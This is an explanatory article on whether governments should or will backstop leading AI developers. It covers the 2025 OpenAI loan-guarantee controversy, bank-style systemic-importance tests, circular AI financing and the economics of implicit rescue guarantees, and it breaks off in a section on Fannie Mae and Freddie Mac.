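# Government Backstops for Systemically Important AI Developers

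## What a government backstop is and how AI developers came to discuss one

A government backstop is a stated or expected commitment by the government to bear losses that private parties cannot or will not bear. With deposit insurance, for example, a public fund repays depositors up to a limit when a bank fails. Since late 2025, people in American industry and politics have argued over whether the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, should have a backstop, or will end up with one even if nobody plans it.

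The word "backstop" refers to two different commitments. A credit backstop protects those who finance a company, for example through a loan guarantee or a rescue. Under a liability backstop, the government pays for harm to third parties beyond what the company and its insurers can pay. A developer could need either one without the other, since it could run out of money without harming anyone or cause a disaster while profitable. The American debate began with remarks that did not clearly distinguish the two.

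### The Cowen–Altman exchange

On 17 October 2025 the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, before a conference audience. In the transcript, Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), Cowen said the federal government insures nuclear plants because people are nervous about them, even if the plants are quite safe. (In practice, private insurers and reactor owners pay first.) He asked whether AI companies were heading the same way.

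Altman replied that the federal government is more or less the insurer of last resort for anything that gets big enough, "whether or not they are on paper", and cited past financial crises and insurance companies' blunders. He thought the government would end up in that position because of the economic impact he expected from AI. He added that he probably meant this differently from Cowen and did not expect the government to write the insurance policies, as it perhaps does for nuclear plants.

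Cowen then drew a distinction that has stuck, between an insurer of last resort and an insurer of first resort. An insurer of last resort pays only after private funds and insurance have run out. An insurer of first resort writes the cover itself from the start, so it sets the premium, decides which risks to accept and pays from the first dollar. Cowen called last resort inevitable and said his worry was first resort. Altman did not want first resort either. When Cowen brought up the government's new practice of taking shares in companies such as Intel, Altman said he could see the government getting more involved and having strong opinions about AI companies. But he thought the companies should do the work, with the government as a partner, and he returned to the earlier point: "I don't want them writing our insurance policies."

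Altman was making a forecast in this exchange, not a request, and the forecast was ambiguous. Cowen had asked about accidents, but Altman's examples came from finance, where governments have mostly protected the creditors and customers of failing firms. A listener could reasonably hear a prediction about who pays after an AI disaster, or a prediction that Washington would rescue OpenAI. The second reading matters even if no official ever promises anything, because lenders who expect a rescue will offer lower interest rates today. Economists use the term "implicit guarantee" for support that lenders and investors expect and price in even though it is written nowhere.

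### What OpenAI asked for, and what it denied

Ten days after the interview, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote to Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Most of the letter concerns electricity. Lehane wanted a national target of 100 gigawatts of new generating capacity a year to close a gap with China, but two of his requests concerned public money for industry.

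Lehane asked the administration to work with Congress to extend the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit, which rewards investment in American chip manufacturing, to the chip industry's suppliers, grid equipment, AI servers and AI data centres. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Urges Trump Administration to Expand Chips Act Incentives for AI Infrastructure* (2025) puts the credit at 35 per cent. He also requested grants, cost-sharing agreements, loans or loan guarantees for manufacturers of transformers, switchgear and cables, and for producers of materials such as copper and electrical steel, where he said China was distorting the market.

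OpenAI's letter named data centres in its request for tax credits but not in its request for loan support. This difference matters because only a loan guarantee is a backstop, although both are subsidies. A tax credit costs the Treasury a known share of each investment and leaves any later losses with owners and lenders. A guarantee may cost the Treasury nothing for years, and then a great deal if the borrower defaults.

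The recording of the Cowen interview came out on 5 November (Conversations with Tyler, 2025). The same day, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, spoke at a *Wall Street Journal* conference about how to finance AI chips. A blog post, Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI Sarah Friar sparks firestorm in suggesting federal government “backstop”* (2025), reproduces the exchange. Friar said the company was looking to banks, private equity and maybe government. When the interviewer asked whether she meant a subsidy, she answered that she meant first of all "the backstop, the guarantee that allows the financing to happen". Asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, she replied, "Exactly." She said no when asked whether anything tangible was in the works.

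Friar also correctly explained what a guarantee would do. A guarantee is a promise to repay a lender if the borrower does not. It lowers the interest rate, because the lender faces less risk, and raises the loan-to-value ratio, the share of an asset's price that a lender will advance. Suppose a developer wants to buy $10 billion of chips. The bank worries that the chips will soon be obsolete, so it lends only $5 billion, at 10 per cent interest, and the owners must put in the other $5 billion. With a federal guarantee, the bank lends $8 billion at 5 per cent. The owners put in only $2 billion, and yearly interest falls from $500 million to $400 million even though the loan is larger. If the company then fails and the chips sell for $3 billion, the owners lose $2 billion, the bank loses nothing, and taxpayers lose $5 billion. Without the guarantee, the owners would have lost $5 billion and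 the bank $2 billion.

Investors and politicians reacted badly, and Friar soon withdrew the remark. According to AFP's *After criticism, OpenAI retracts government guarantee idea* (2025), she wrote on LinkedIn that "OpenAI is not seeking a government backstop for our infrastructure commitments" and that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point". She said she had meant that American strength in technology depends on industrial capacity, which the private sector and government must build together.

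Altman followed on 6 November with a long post on X. AFP's *OpenAI boss calls on governments to build AI infrastructure* (2025) quotes him: "We do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters." Altman wrote that taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad business decisions, and that if OpenAI made mistakes it couldn't fix, it should fail. He thought it might make sense for governments to build and own computing capacity, provided they also kept the gains. He put OpenAI's revenue at a little over $20 billion a year and its infrastructure commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Those commitments were roughly seventy times its annual revenue, which partly explains why people were asking about government guarantees.

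Altman did confirm that OpenAI had discussed federal loan guarantees for building chip factories in the United States. Reuters' *OpenAI discussed government loan guarantees for chip plants, not data centers* (2025) reports that OpenAI, like other companies, held such talks after the government called for a stronger domestic supply chain, but had not formally applied for any financing. According to CIOL (2025), Altman argued that chip plants serve national security and industrial policy, whereas a guarantee for data centres would underwrite a private benefit.

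OpenAI's *Electrons Are Destiny*, a policy paper from September 2025, supported wider federal loan guarantees "to allow AI companies to confidently purchase US-made chips at scale" and listed lower financing costs for those companies among the benefits. These guarantees would support buyers of chips rather than builders of factories, and the chips would go into data centres, so the distinction between chip plants and data centres is less clear than the post suggested. Friar's remark closely matches the paper's proposal. Altman's denial is consistent with the proposal only if guaranteeing the processors inside a data centre does not count as guaranteeing the data centre, or if OpenAI had dropped the idea by then.

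The 6 November post also clarified part of the Cowen interview. According to CIOL, Altman accepted the state as insurer of last resort for catastrophes that only a government could deal with, such as a country-scale AI-driven cyberattack, but rejected it as a financier of private construction. By then the press had already linked the two subjects. Gizmodo set the podcast answer beside Friar's remark and observed that an average listener might hear several OpenAI executives asking the government not to let the company fail. PC Gamer explained "insurer of last resort" by referring to the banks in 2008, an understandable reading because Altman had himself used financial crises as the example.

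### The government's answer and Senator Warren's letters

David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, responded on the day of Altman's post that there would be no federal bailout for AI, according to WMBD Radio. He said that if one of the country's leading developers failed, others would take its place. A bailout usually means public money for a company that can no longer pay its debts, and the government need not have promised it beforehand. The next day, unnamed officials told reporters that the administration had no plans to consider a financial backstop for AI companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025). These refusals concerned the companies' finances and did not settle who would pay the victims of an accident.

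Altman continued to defend the tax credit, calling it "super different than loan guarantees to OpenAI" (*OpenAI's Altman urges US to expand Chips Act tax credit*, The Star, 2025). The two do differ in who bears the losses, but he was still asking for public money that would benefit OpenAI.

Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, suggested in a letter of 18 November to Sacks and Kratsios that OpenAI might be deliberately entangling itself with the government and the wider economy until the government had no choice but to step in (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). She asked what assistance the administration planned, whether officials had met AI companies to discuss it, whether anyone had prepared "an explicit or implicit backstop", and how taxpayers would share in the benefits of one. She did not object to loan guarantees or tax credits as such, and called them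 important tools.

She went further than the documents on one point, writing that OpenAI had asked for loan guarantees or grants under the Defense Production Act to prop up its commercial data centres. The Act lets the president steer and finance industrial production. Lehane had named it as a source of money for makers of grid equipment and materials, so OpenAI would gain from cheaper transformers but would not be the borrower.

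In her second letter, sent to Altman on 28 January, Warren (2026) noted that he had declined guarantees for OpenAI's data centres but had not rejected federal loans and guarantees for the AI industry as a whole. OpenAI, given its commitments, would be among the main beneficiaries of any industry-wide scheme, she argued, and she asked whether the company stood by the October letter and how much a federal guarantee would save it in interest. She added that Sacks had still not answered her first letter.

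### Terms for the other kind of backstop

Nearly all of this quarrel was about credit. The question Cowen had actually put, about accidents, needs some further vocabulary.

An indemnity is a promise to pay damages that another party owes. It works much like a guarantee, except that it covers money a company owes because it injured someone rather than money it borrowed. For instance, a government might require a developer to pay the first $10 billion of claims after an accident and promise to pay the rest.

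Reinsurance is insurance that insurers buy to cover part of their own losses. An insurer that can bear a loss of only $500 million can still sell a customer $5 billion of cover if a reinsurer takes the upper $4.5 billion. If a government is the reinsurer, it need never deal with the AI developer, because the private insurer sets the premium, inspects the developer and handles the claims. Public reinsurance is therefore one way for a government to cover losses too large for private insurers without writing the policies itself, which is roughly what Altman and Cowen both said they could accept.

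A company is judgment-proof when it owes more in damages than it can pay, which weakens liability as a deterrent. Either a $20 billion accident or a $2 trillion one would ruin a firm worth $20 billion, so liability alone gives its owners no financial reason to spend more on preventing the larger accident than the smaller one.

Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear part of the loss. Warren accused OpenAI of moral hazard. In the chip loan above, owners with $2 billion at stake instead of $5 billion have less reason to be cautious. The effect is harder to predict with liability. A judgment-proof company already leaves its victims to bear the losses it can't cover. A public promise to pay those victims moves these losses to taxpayers, and whether the company then becomes more careless depends a good deal on what it must pay for the promise and on the safety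 conditions attached.

### Whom a backstop protects

A backstop might protect a developer's lenders and shareholders, people its systems harm, or users who depend on its service. These groups overlap little, as a hypothetical case shows.

Corvane, an imaginary developer, owes its lenders $40 billion. Two thousand hospitals use its model to schedule staff and operations. One of Corvane's AI agents corrupts the records of a payments network, and the businesses on that network lose $100 billion. Corvane has $1 billion of liability insurance and assets that would fetch $10 billion. It goes bankrupt and switches off its servers. If the lenders and the businesses rank equally in the bankruptcy, the lenders recover about $3 billion and the businesses about $8 billion, including the insurance.

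Now suppose the government had guaranteed Corvane's loans. The lenders would get their $40 billion back, and the Treasury would take over their claim in the bankruptcy. The businesses would still receive about $8 billion, and the hospitals would still lose their scheduling system overnight.

If the government had instead promised to cover damages that Corvane couldn't pay, the businesses would receive the missing $92 billion. The lenders and hospitals would be no better off. The hospitals need someone to keep the servers running for perhaps six months while they move to another supplier. The government could fund that for a small fraction of either sum, without paying the lenders or the businesses.

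Shareholders lose everything in each version, although a loan guarantee would have helped them before the accident by letting Corvane borrow cheaply. Afterward, the government could save their stake only by rescuing the company itself. A rescue would probably keep the hospitals' service running too, but it would help the businesses only if the money also covered their claims.

In his post of 6 November, Altman rejected public protection for lenders and shareholders but accepted a public role in catastrophes. He offered users no public protection, writing that if OpenAI failed, other companies would go on "servicing customers". That would help the hospitals in this case only if they could switch in time.

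## When an AI developer is systemically important

A developer is systemically important if its failure or sudden withdrawal would seriously damage the wider economy, essential services or national security. Altman in effect denied that OpenAI fits this definition when he said other companies would go on serving customers if it failed. American law has a category for systemically important banks but none for AI companies. People who call an AI company "too big to fail" are borrowing the idea from banking.

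### How regulators identify systemically important banks

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which brings together central banks and bank regulators, scores the world's largest banks each year on five criteria:

- Size: the bank's total lending and other exposures.
- Interconnection: what it owes other financial institutions and what they owe it.
- Substitutability: how much customers rely on it for services, such as payments and the safekeeping of securities, that other banks might struggle to take over.
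- Complexity: its derivatives and hard-to-value assets, which make a failed bank slow to wind up.
- Cross-border activity: its claims and debts abroad, which bring in several countries' courts and regulators.

For each criterion, the committee measures a bank's share of the total for all the banks in its sample, and the bank's score is the average of the five shares. A bank with 3 per cent of the size, 2 per cent of the interconnection, 4 per cent of the substitutability measure, 1 per cent of the complexity and 2 per cent of the cross-border activity scores 2.4 per cent. Banks above the threshold of 1.3 per cent must fund more of their business with shareholders' money. The score measures how much damage a failure would do, not how likely failure is, so a healthy bank can have the highest score.

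In the United States, the Federal Reserve applies its own version of this test to banks. For other financial companies, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council after the 2008 crisis, chaired by the Treasury secretary. The council can put a company under Federal Reserve supervision if the company's distress could threaten the country's financial stability and two-thirds of the council, including the secretary, vote to do so. It designated three insurers (AIG, Prudential and MetLife) and the lender GE Capital in 2013 and 2014. MetLife won a court case against its designation, and the council had released the other three by the end of 2018.

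Designation by the Financial Stability Oversight Council brings supervision and stricter rules, but no promise of a rescue. The council can designate only companies that get at least 85 per cent of their revenue from finance or hold at least 85 per cent of their assets in it, so it couldn't designate OpenAI, however much OpenAI owed.

### "Systemic risk" in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act uses the phrase "systemic risk" differently, for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, when their capabilities and reach could cause large-scale harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can designate other models. The developer must test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

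These rules apply regardless of whether a developer can pay its debts. They would cover a rich company with a powerful model and few customers, even though its bankruptcy would affect very few people. If a payroll company that served half of Europe with a small model closed, millions of people might go unpaid, but the rules would not cover it.

### Debt, circular investment and purchase commitments

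AI companies have given regulators more evidence of interconnection than of any of the other four bank criteria. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) examined 14 disclosed deals among AI companies since 2023 in its October 2026 *Global Financial Stability Report*. The deals involved about $300 billion of equity investment, $650 billion of debt and $1.4 trillion of promised future purchases, according to Financial Express' *$650 bn in debt, $1.4 tn in future revenue*. These sums measure different things and can't be added together. The $1.4 trillion covers several companies, although it matches Altman's 2025 figure for OpenAI's commitments alone.

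Critics call such deals circular because money goes out as investment and comes back as orders. Suppose a cloud company buys $10 billion of shares in a developer, guarantees $20 billion of its borrowing and receives an order from it for $50 billion of computing. If the developer fails, the cloud company simultaneously loses its investment and the rest of the order, and may owe the lenders $20 billion. The IMF calls this wrong-way risk. It found that a handful of recipients accounted for most of the financing and promised purchases, although the investors behind them were generally sound. According to Quartz (2026), the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, had warned in June that companies often disclose the terms of these deals poorly and might pledge the same asset more than once.

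Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October 2026 ahead of a planned stock-market listing, shows commitments including about $114.5 billion to Google Cloud, $110 billion to Amazon Web Services, $44.9 billion to Microsoft and up to $120.5 billion to SpaceX, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Files for IPO at up to $2 Trillion Valuation*.

Anthropic redacted the total of its computing commitments. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* explains that outside estimates differ because they count different things. Reuters took its figure of at least $518 billion over a decade from an earlier confidential draft. About 80 per cent of that amount is payable regardless of use or cannot be cancelled. MarketWatch's $807 billion includes both firm commitments and spending that may never happen.

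Tom's Hardware estimates in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost an average of about $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter was running at about $46 billion a year. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, notes that these bills are fixed while customers can leave at any time. But Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still holds $131 billion in cash, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. That would cover the five deals for about fifteen months with no revenue.

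Nvidia's accounts show OpenAI's links to its suppliers. In August 2026 Nvidia guaranteed leases on nine data-centre buildings in Ohio, which OpenAI will rent for 20 years. Each guarantee takes effect only when a building is ready, starting in Nvidia's 2029 financial year, according to ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías y eleva sus compromisos* (2026). Nvidia's exposure could reach $105 billion, and would then shrink as OpenAI pays its rent. Nvidia has so far paid nothing on any of its guarantees. The lease guarantees are a credit backstop from a chip maker instead of a government, and they carry wrong-way risk because Nvidia would have to pay just as a major user of its chips ran out of money.

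The IMF has not called any of this a threat to the financial system. In April 2026 it wrote that the effect of circular financing on stability "appears modest currently". By October it warned that an AI sell-off could become systemic if other weaknesses amplified it, as MyJoyOnline's *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks* reports. In one IMF scenario, a reversal of AI investment lowers world GDP by up to 0.4 per cent by 2028. Tom's Hardware's *AI sector wipeout risks global financial contagion, IMF report warns* adds that heavy borrowing could make the shock harsher, though the IMF's stress test found banks broadly resilient. But banks holding 22 per cent of global banking assets had weak capital after the test, up from 18 per cent a year earlier.

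### Dependence by firms and public services

Britain and the EU already have procedures for deciding when a technology supplier has become critical to the financial sector. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, lets three financial regulators jointly name critical suppliers and supervise them directly. The regulators consider how many financial firms use a supplier, how important those firms are, whether the firms need its service for critical functions, and how hard it would be to switch.

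In November 2025, EU regulators named 19 companies as critical technology providers to the finance industry, according to Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025). The list includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, Bloomberg and the telecoms company Orange, as National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered 'critical' tech providers to financial sector* reports.

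In Britain the Treasury can designate a supplier as critical if disruption there could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. It first consults the Bank of England and two other regulators. The first four designations, of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, took effect on 13 July 2026, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. Regulators can now gather information from these companies, assess their resilience and enforce rules on them. The companies must also plan for the orderly end of a critical service, including its transfer to someone else.

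British oversight covers only the resilience of services supplied to financial firms, and those firms remain responsible for their own contingency plans, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*. Neither regime gives a supplier any claim on public money.

None of these designated companies has developing AI models as its main business. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all develop models, but regulators designated them as suppliers of cloud and other technology services to finance. The absence of OpenAI and Anthropic is only weak evidence that they are not critical. Both regimes are new, and a bank that uses a developer's model through Amazon's cloud may appear to depend on Amazon rather than on the developer. Hospitals, tax offices and power companies fall outside both regimes, so the designations would not reflect their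 dependence on a particular model.

### Defence and rivalry with China

National security is an argument for treating an AI developer as systemically important that has no counterpart among the criteria for banks. The argument is that the United States must not lose a leading developer while it competes with China. In *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, Albergotti (2025) quotes the journalist Shakeel Hashim, who thinks bailouts are the natural endpoint if winning that race really is existential.

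That conclusion follows only if the country would lose the developer's abilities along with the company. If American rivals hired its engineers and took over its computing capacity, the country might lose little. The government can also block a foreign buyer without paying the company's debts. A rescue makes more sense where the military relies on one developer's model in systems that would take years to rebuild, but there is little public evidence of how common that is.

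The administration has treated one leading developer as dispensable. It designated Anthropic a national security supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow unrestricted military use of its technology, according to IBTimes UK. Anthropic sued, and the dispute remains under appeal. The designation may have been a bargaining move, but it is hard to reconcile with a belief that the military couldn't manage without the company.

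Pentagon officials may have regarded Nvidia's management as a security matter. Horowitz, a columnist who opposes AI bailouts, cites a *Washington Post* report that they discussed using the Defense Production Act to pressure the company's board during a dispute over its chief executive.

### The case that technology firms are unlike banks

A bank takes deposits that customers can withdraw at any time and lends the money out for years. If depositors fear that the bank will fail, they withdraw their money. The bank then has to sell assets at a loss, and it may fail even if the fear was unfounded. Depositors at similar banks then become afraid too. AI developers have no depositors, their shareholders can't demand their money back, and their suppliers have contracts that last for years.

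Bankruptcy also works better for a technology company than for a bank. A court can let the company keep operating while it gets out of contracts and looks for a buyer, and its models and servers still work. A bank would lose its customers within days. Rivals gain from a developer's failure too, because they can hire its staff and win its customers. Albergotti recalls that when OpenAI's board fired Altman, almost all of the company's employees said they would leave for Microsoft. In his view, a technology company is really a group of talented people, and its failure usefully disperses them.

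Zitron, in *AI Isn't Too Big To Fail*, compares data-centre lending with the mortgage market of 2008. By the middle of that year Americans owed nearly $9 trillion on mortgages, and lenders had packaged more than 60 per cent of mortgages into securities that investors traded and bet on. American data-centre credit deals in 2025 came to $178.5 billion, and lenders often release the money in stages during construction. Zitron also rejects share prices as grounds for a bailout. Nvidia makes up 7 to 8 per cent of the S&P 500, but Exxon Mobil made up about 5 per cent in 2008 and then fell for years without a bailout.

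Some of this is out of date. The IMF's debt figure of $650 billion is more than three times Zitron's, though it covers several years, and Zitron's remark that OpenAI and Anthropic have credit lines rather than large loans leaves out their purchase commitments. But even $650 billion is only about 7 per cent of the mortgage debt of 2008, so the point about scale still holds.

The point about runs is weaker, because the lenders behind AI companies can face runs of their own. Two IMF economists warn in Mint's *AI, bond yields, cyber top IMF risks to global financial markets* that pension funds and insurers could face sudden demands for cash and all sell the same assets. Companies that aren't banks can also endanger the financial system. AIG, an insurer, needed a rescue in 2008 because it had promised to cover losses on mortgage securities and had to hand over cash as their prices fell. Nvidia's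 Ohio guarantees are also promises to cover someone else's default, but they start years from now and shrink as OpenAI pays rent, so a similar sudden collapse is much less likely.

### Whether another developer would take its place

David Sacks rejected a bailout because he thought other developers would replace any that failed. "The U.S. has at least 5 major frontier model companies," he wrote. Whether he is right depends on how the developer fails.

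If one developer runs out of money while the rest stay healthy, Sacks is largely right that the others could take its place. Customers would have some warning, a court could keep the service running, and rivals would want the staff and computing capacity, though shareholders and suppliers would lose heavily. But the five developers are not fully separate. Google and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, are both rivals of Anthropic and among its largest suppliers. If Anthropic failed, both would lose a large customer just when they were supposed to take its place.

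Having several AI developers offers little protection if investors lose faith in AI and stop funding all of them at once. If each of five developers had a 10 per cent chance of failing in a given year, and their failures were independent, the chance of all five failing would be 1 in 100,000. If half of each developer's risk came from a single shock that would cause all five to fail, the chance would be at least 1 in 20.

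Even then, AI services would probably not disappear. Google and Meta can pay for models out of their advertising revenue. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion serving customers, so a new owner could profitably run its existing models without training new ones. Suppliers, lenders and shareholders would suffer most of the damage, which is the shock in the IMF's scenario, and saving one developer would do little to stop it.

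The third possibility is that a model suddenly becomes unavailable. A court order, a cyberattack or the discovery of a dangerous flaw could force a solvent developer to switch it off. The other companies Sacks cited would still be in business, but a hospital can't switch models immediately because it has to connect the replacement to its records, test it and retrain staff. Rivals might also lack the capacity for a rush of new customers. Anthropic told investors that demand for its models has consistently exceeded its computing supply.

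Cloud computing offers a precedent. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* describes an October 2025 outage that disrupted many financial firms. Several large cloud companies were competing for these firms' business, but the important factor was how quickly customers could switch.

### Which companies meet the test today

Large cloud providers have the strongest claim to systemic importance because the financial sector depends on them. Regulators in two jurisdictions have examined this dependence and designated several providers. The providers' finances are a smaller worry for now, although their share of the world's investment-grade bond issuance has risen from less than 1 per cent in 2024 to 10 per cent, according to The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*. Specialist cloud companies look much weaker financially.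 Horowitz, citing Reuters, reports that insuring CoreWeave's debt against default costs about 13 per cent of the insured amount per year. But CoreWeave owes about $50 billion, which is small compared with the banking system.

The case for treating chip makers as systemically important is financial and strategic. Nvidia reported that data centres brought in $107.6 billion of its $115.8 billion in quarterly revenue. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the company's commitments to buy supplies have reached $390 billion. A collapse in AI spending would therefore spread quickly from Nvidia to its suppliers. Customers would have more time if Nvidia stopped shipping new chips, because those already in data centres would keep working. Zitron dismisses the idea that Nvidia is systemically important but makes an exception for TSMC,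 the Taiwanese manufacturer of many of the world's most advanced chips. Its factories would be far harder to replace than a developer's model.

The evidence does not yet show that any stand-alone developer is systemically important in the way a large bank is. A single developer's failure would badly hurt its investors and suppliers, but on present figures the wider economy could absorb the loss. The most likely exception is a developer whose model many essential services use and can't quickly replace. To find out whether such a model exists, a government would have to ask hospitals, utilities and its own agencies how long they could work without the models they use.

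## Whether a government can refuse to rescue

When David Sacks ruled out a federal bailout for AI, no developer was failing, so the refusal was easy to make. Lenders have to judge whether the government would still refuse in an emergency. Suppose a large developer collapses and the government could spend $20 billion to prevent $100 billion in damage to the economy. Refusing would teach future lenders to be careful, but that benefit would come years later and the damage within weeks. Even a government that had sincerely promised never to pay would be tempted to. Economists call this a commitment problem: the government would do better if it could bind itself in advance, but nothing forces it to keep its promise when the emergency comes.

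Some researchers conclude that a government should admit it will pay and charge for the protection. Their argument has four steps:

1. After a disaster, a government will find it cheaper to pay than to let the damage spread.
2. Lenders, investors and developers know this beforehand.
3. Developers therefore already have an implicit guarantee, for which they pay nothing.
4. An explicit backstop, with a price and conditions, would therefore reduce moral hazard.

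In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Cristian Trout makes a detailed argument, applied to AI, that governments can't credibly refuse to bail out a critical industry or help the victims of a major disaster, and that they often fail to charge for this protection. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which offers insurance for AI agents and could gain from wider use of insurance, though it did not fund the article. He is mainly concerned with accidents, whereas most evidence on implicit guarantees comes from debt.

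### Charity hazard and the cost of refusing

Charity hazard occurs when people take less care because they expect government aid to limit their losses. For example, a family that expects federal help after a flood may build beside a river and not buy flood insurance. Ordinary insurance also makes people less careful, but an insurer can charge careless customers more, while the government does not charge the family for the aid it expects.

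An AI developer could benefit from such aid without a bailout. Trout's examples include emergency services that contain an accident, relief for victims, and cheap loans or government contracts that help the industry recover. In each case taxpayers bear costs the developer would otherwise face.

Trout sets two conditions for charity hazard in frontier AI, the part of the industry that builds the most capable models. A catastrophe must be large enough to force an emergency response, and the government must consider the industry important enough to prop up afterward. He thinks the first condition holds until researchers can rule out more of the catastrophes experts warn about, such as AI agents disabling critical infrastructure. He thinks the second is increasingly likely to hold, because administrations of both parties have come to treat AI as vital to the economy and national security.

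The first condition shows only that a large enough disaster is possible. The less likely a developer thinks that disaster is, the less the prospect of aid affects its decisions today. As for the second, a government can consider AI vital and still let one company fail, as Sacks said it would.

Trout himself offers some evidence that a government might not rescue a developer. His brief look at the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill suggests that the companies responsible received little charity. They relied on the government's emergency services and funds, even if they eventually repaid the money. But BP, the main company involved, was rich enough to pay, whereas a developer that caused damage worth several times its own value would not be.

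An AI disaster could also turn the government against the industry. After the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011, strong reactions from regulators and the public hurt the nuclear industry's profits and growth in the United States and Japan. Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years. Trout concludes that anyone who expects this kind of backlash after an AI disaster should think a bailout less likely. However, a government could pay victims and still restrict the industry.

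The best reason to doubt that a government would have to pay is that it might be able to wait. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), a paper on liability for AI, argues that slow or absent government action after an AI incident may be less catastrophic than in a pandemic or financial crisis. A developer, unlike a bank, can keep operating in bankruptcy, so officials might have time to find out whether its lenders' losses were spreading.

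This objection works well against rescuing lenders but less well against helping victims. People who lose their savings or electricity in an AI accident need help quickly, whether or not another company can replace the developer. The government can help them without saving the developer. If it pays the victims and takes over their legal claims, the developer's owners still lose whatever they would have lost in court. The aid may reduce caution more among potential victims than among developers' owners. A bank, for example, might decide not to insure itself against a failure of the AI it uses.

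### How developers gain from seeming indispensable

The second step of the argument concerns expectations, which developers can influence. In *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, a late-2025 essay on OpenAI, Anton Leicht argues that the company gains more from being seen as too big to fail than it would from a bailout. He doubts that a company would recover its energy or investors' trust after being bailed out.

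According to Leicht, the impression gives OpenAI leverage in Washington, where AI developers want faster permits, more electricity and favourable copyright rules. Politicians who might otherwise withdraw support have to consider that doing so could cause a stock-market crash and the collapse of many companies' deals. The impression also reassures investors and foreign governments, which have reason to worry that a risky data-centre project will fall through.

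Leicht traces the impression to three sources. The first is the stock market, whose recent gains depend heavily on AI and matter to any president. The second is OpenAI's deals, because each one gives another company or government a reason to lobby for OpenAI's survival. The third is AI's growing value to the economy and to national strategy. Leicht accepts that the United States needs strong AI companies, and that some public financial support may be justified, but asks whether it needs OpenAI in particular. He agrees with Sacks that it doesn't directly, but thinks it may indirectly, because OpenAI's deals and prominence make it hard to see how the company could fail without bringing down much of the industry.

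Even so, Leicht doubts that a rescue would come. Governments have saved large companies for their jobs or their strategic value, as with the carmakers in 2008–09 and the aircraft maker Lockheed in 1971. OpenAI employs comparatively few people, and a crash would make AI's strategic importance less certain. Other companies could reuse much of the computing equipment and hire the staff. AI is also unpopular, so bailing out a developer could badly hurt a president politically. Leicht thinks Sarah Friar's remark about a backstop hurt OpenAI, because the company had benefited from an unspoken expectation of one.

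Even a modest chance of a rescue would make OpenAI's borrowing cheaper, but Leicht's doubts undermine the claim that everyone knows the government will pay. Governments have sometimes deliberately avoided saying which companies they would save, so that lenders can't rely on a rescue. Economists call this policy constructive ambiguity. In September 2008 the US government let the investment bank Lehman Brothers fail and then saved the insurer AIG.

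Acharya, Anginer and Warburton (2014), in *The End of Market Discipline?*, examined how bond investors reacted when the government rescued a financial company or let one fail. After Lehman failed, borrowing costs rose more for large financial companies than for small ones. After the rescue of the investment bank Bear Stearns, and after the announcement of wider support for banks, they fell more for the large companies. Investors evidently assigned some probability to a rescue and revised it as the government acted. The argument for an explicit backstop can still hold with this weaker second step, but the value of the implicit guarantee then depends on how high the probability is.

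### What an expected rescue is worth

Suppose a developer owes $100 billion and has a 5 per cent chance of defaulting in a given year. If it defaults, lenders lose 60 per cent of their money. Their expected yearly loss is 5 per cent of 60 per cent, or 3 per cent of the debt, so they will charge at least that much in interest.

If lenders see an 80 per cent chance that the government would repay them in full, they expect to bear the loss in only one default out of five, so their expected loss falls to 0.6 per cent. If competition makes them pass on the whole difference, the developer saves 2.4 per cent, or $2.4 billion a year. The government's expected cost is also $2.4 billion a year if the lenders have judged its behaviour correctly, but this cost does not appear in any budget and the developer pays no fee for it.

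The expected rescue also reduces the extra interest the developer pays for taking risks. Suppose the developer adopts a riskier strategy that doubles its chance of default to 10 per cent. Without a rescue, the lenders' expected loss would double to 6 per cent and the developer would pay $3 billion more a year. With an 80 per cent chance of rescue, it would pay only $600 million more. Researchers can therefore look for an implicit guarantee by checking whether a company borrows more cheaply than its risk justifies and whether its interest rate changes too little when its risk changes.

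### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders, pool them into securities and promise to pay investors even if homeowners default. Congress created both companies, but private shareholders owned them before 2008. Their securities carried a statement that the US government did not guarantee them, and Treasury Secretary John Snow told Congress in 2003 that there was no implicit guarantee.

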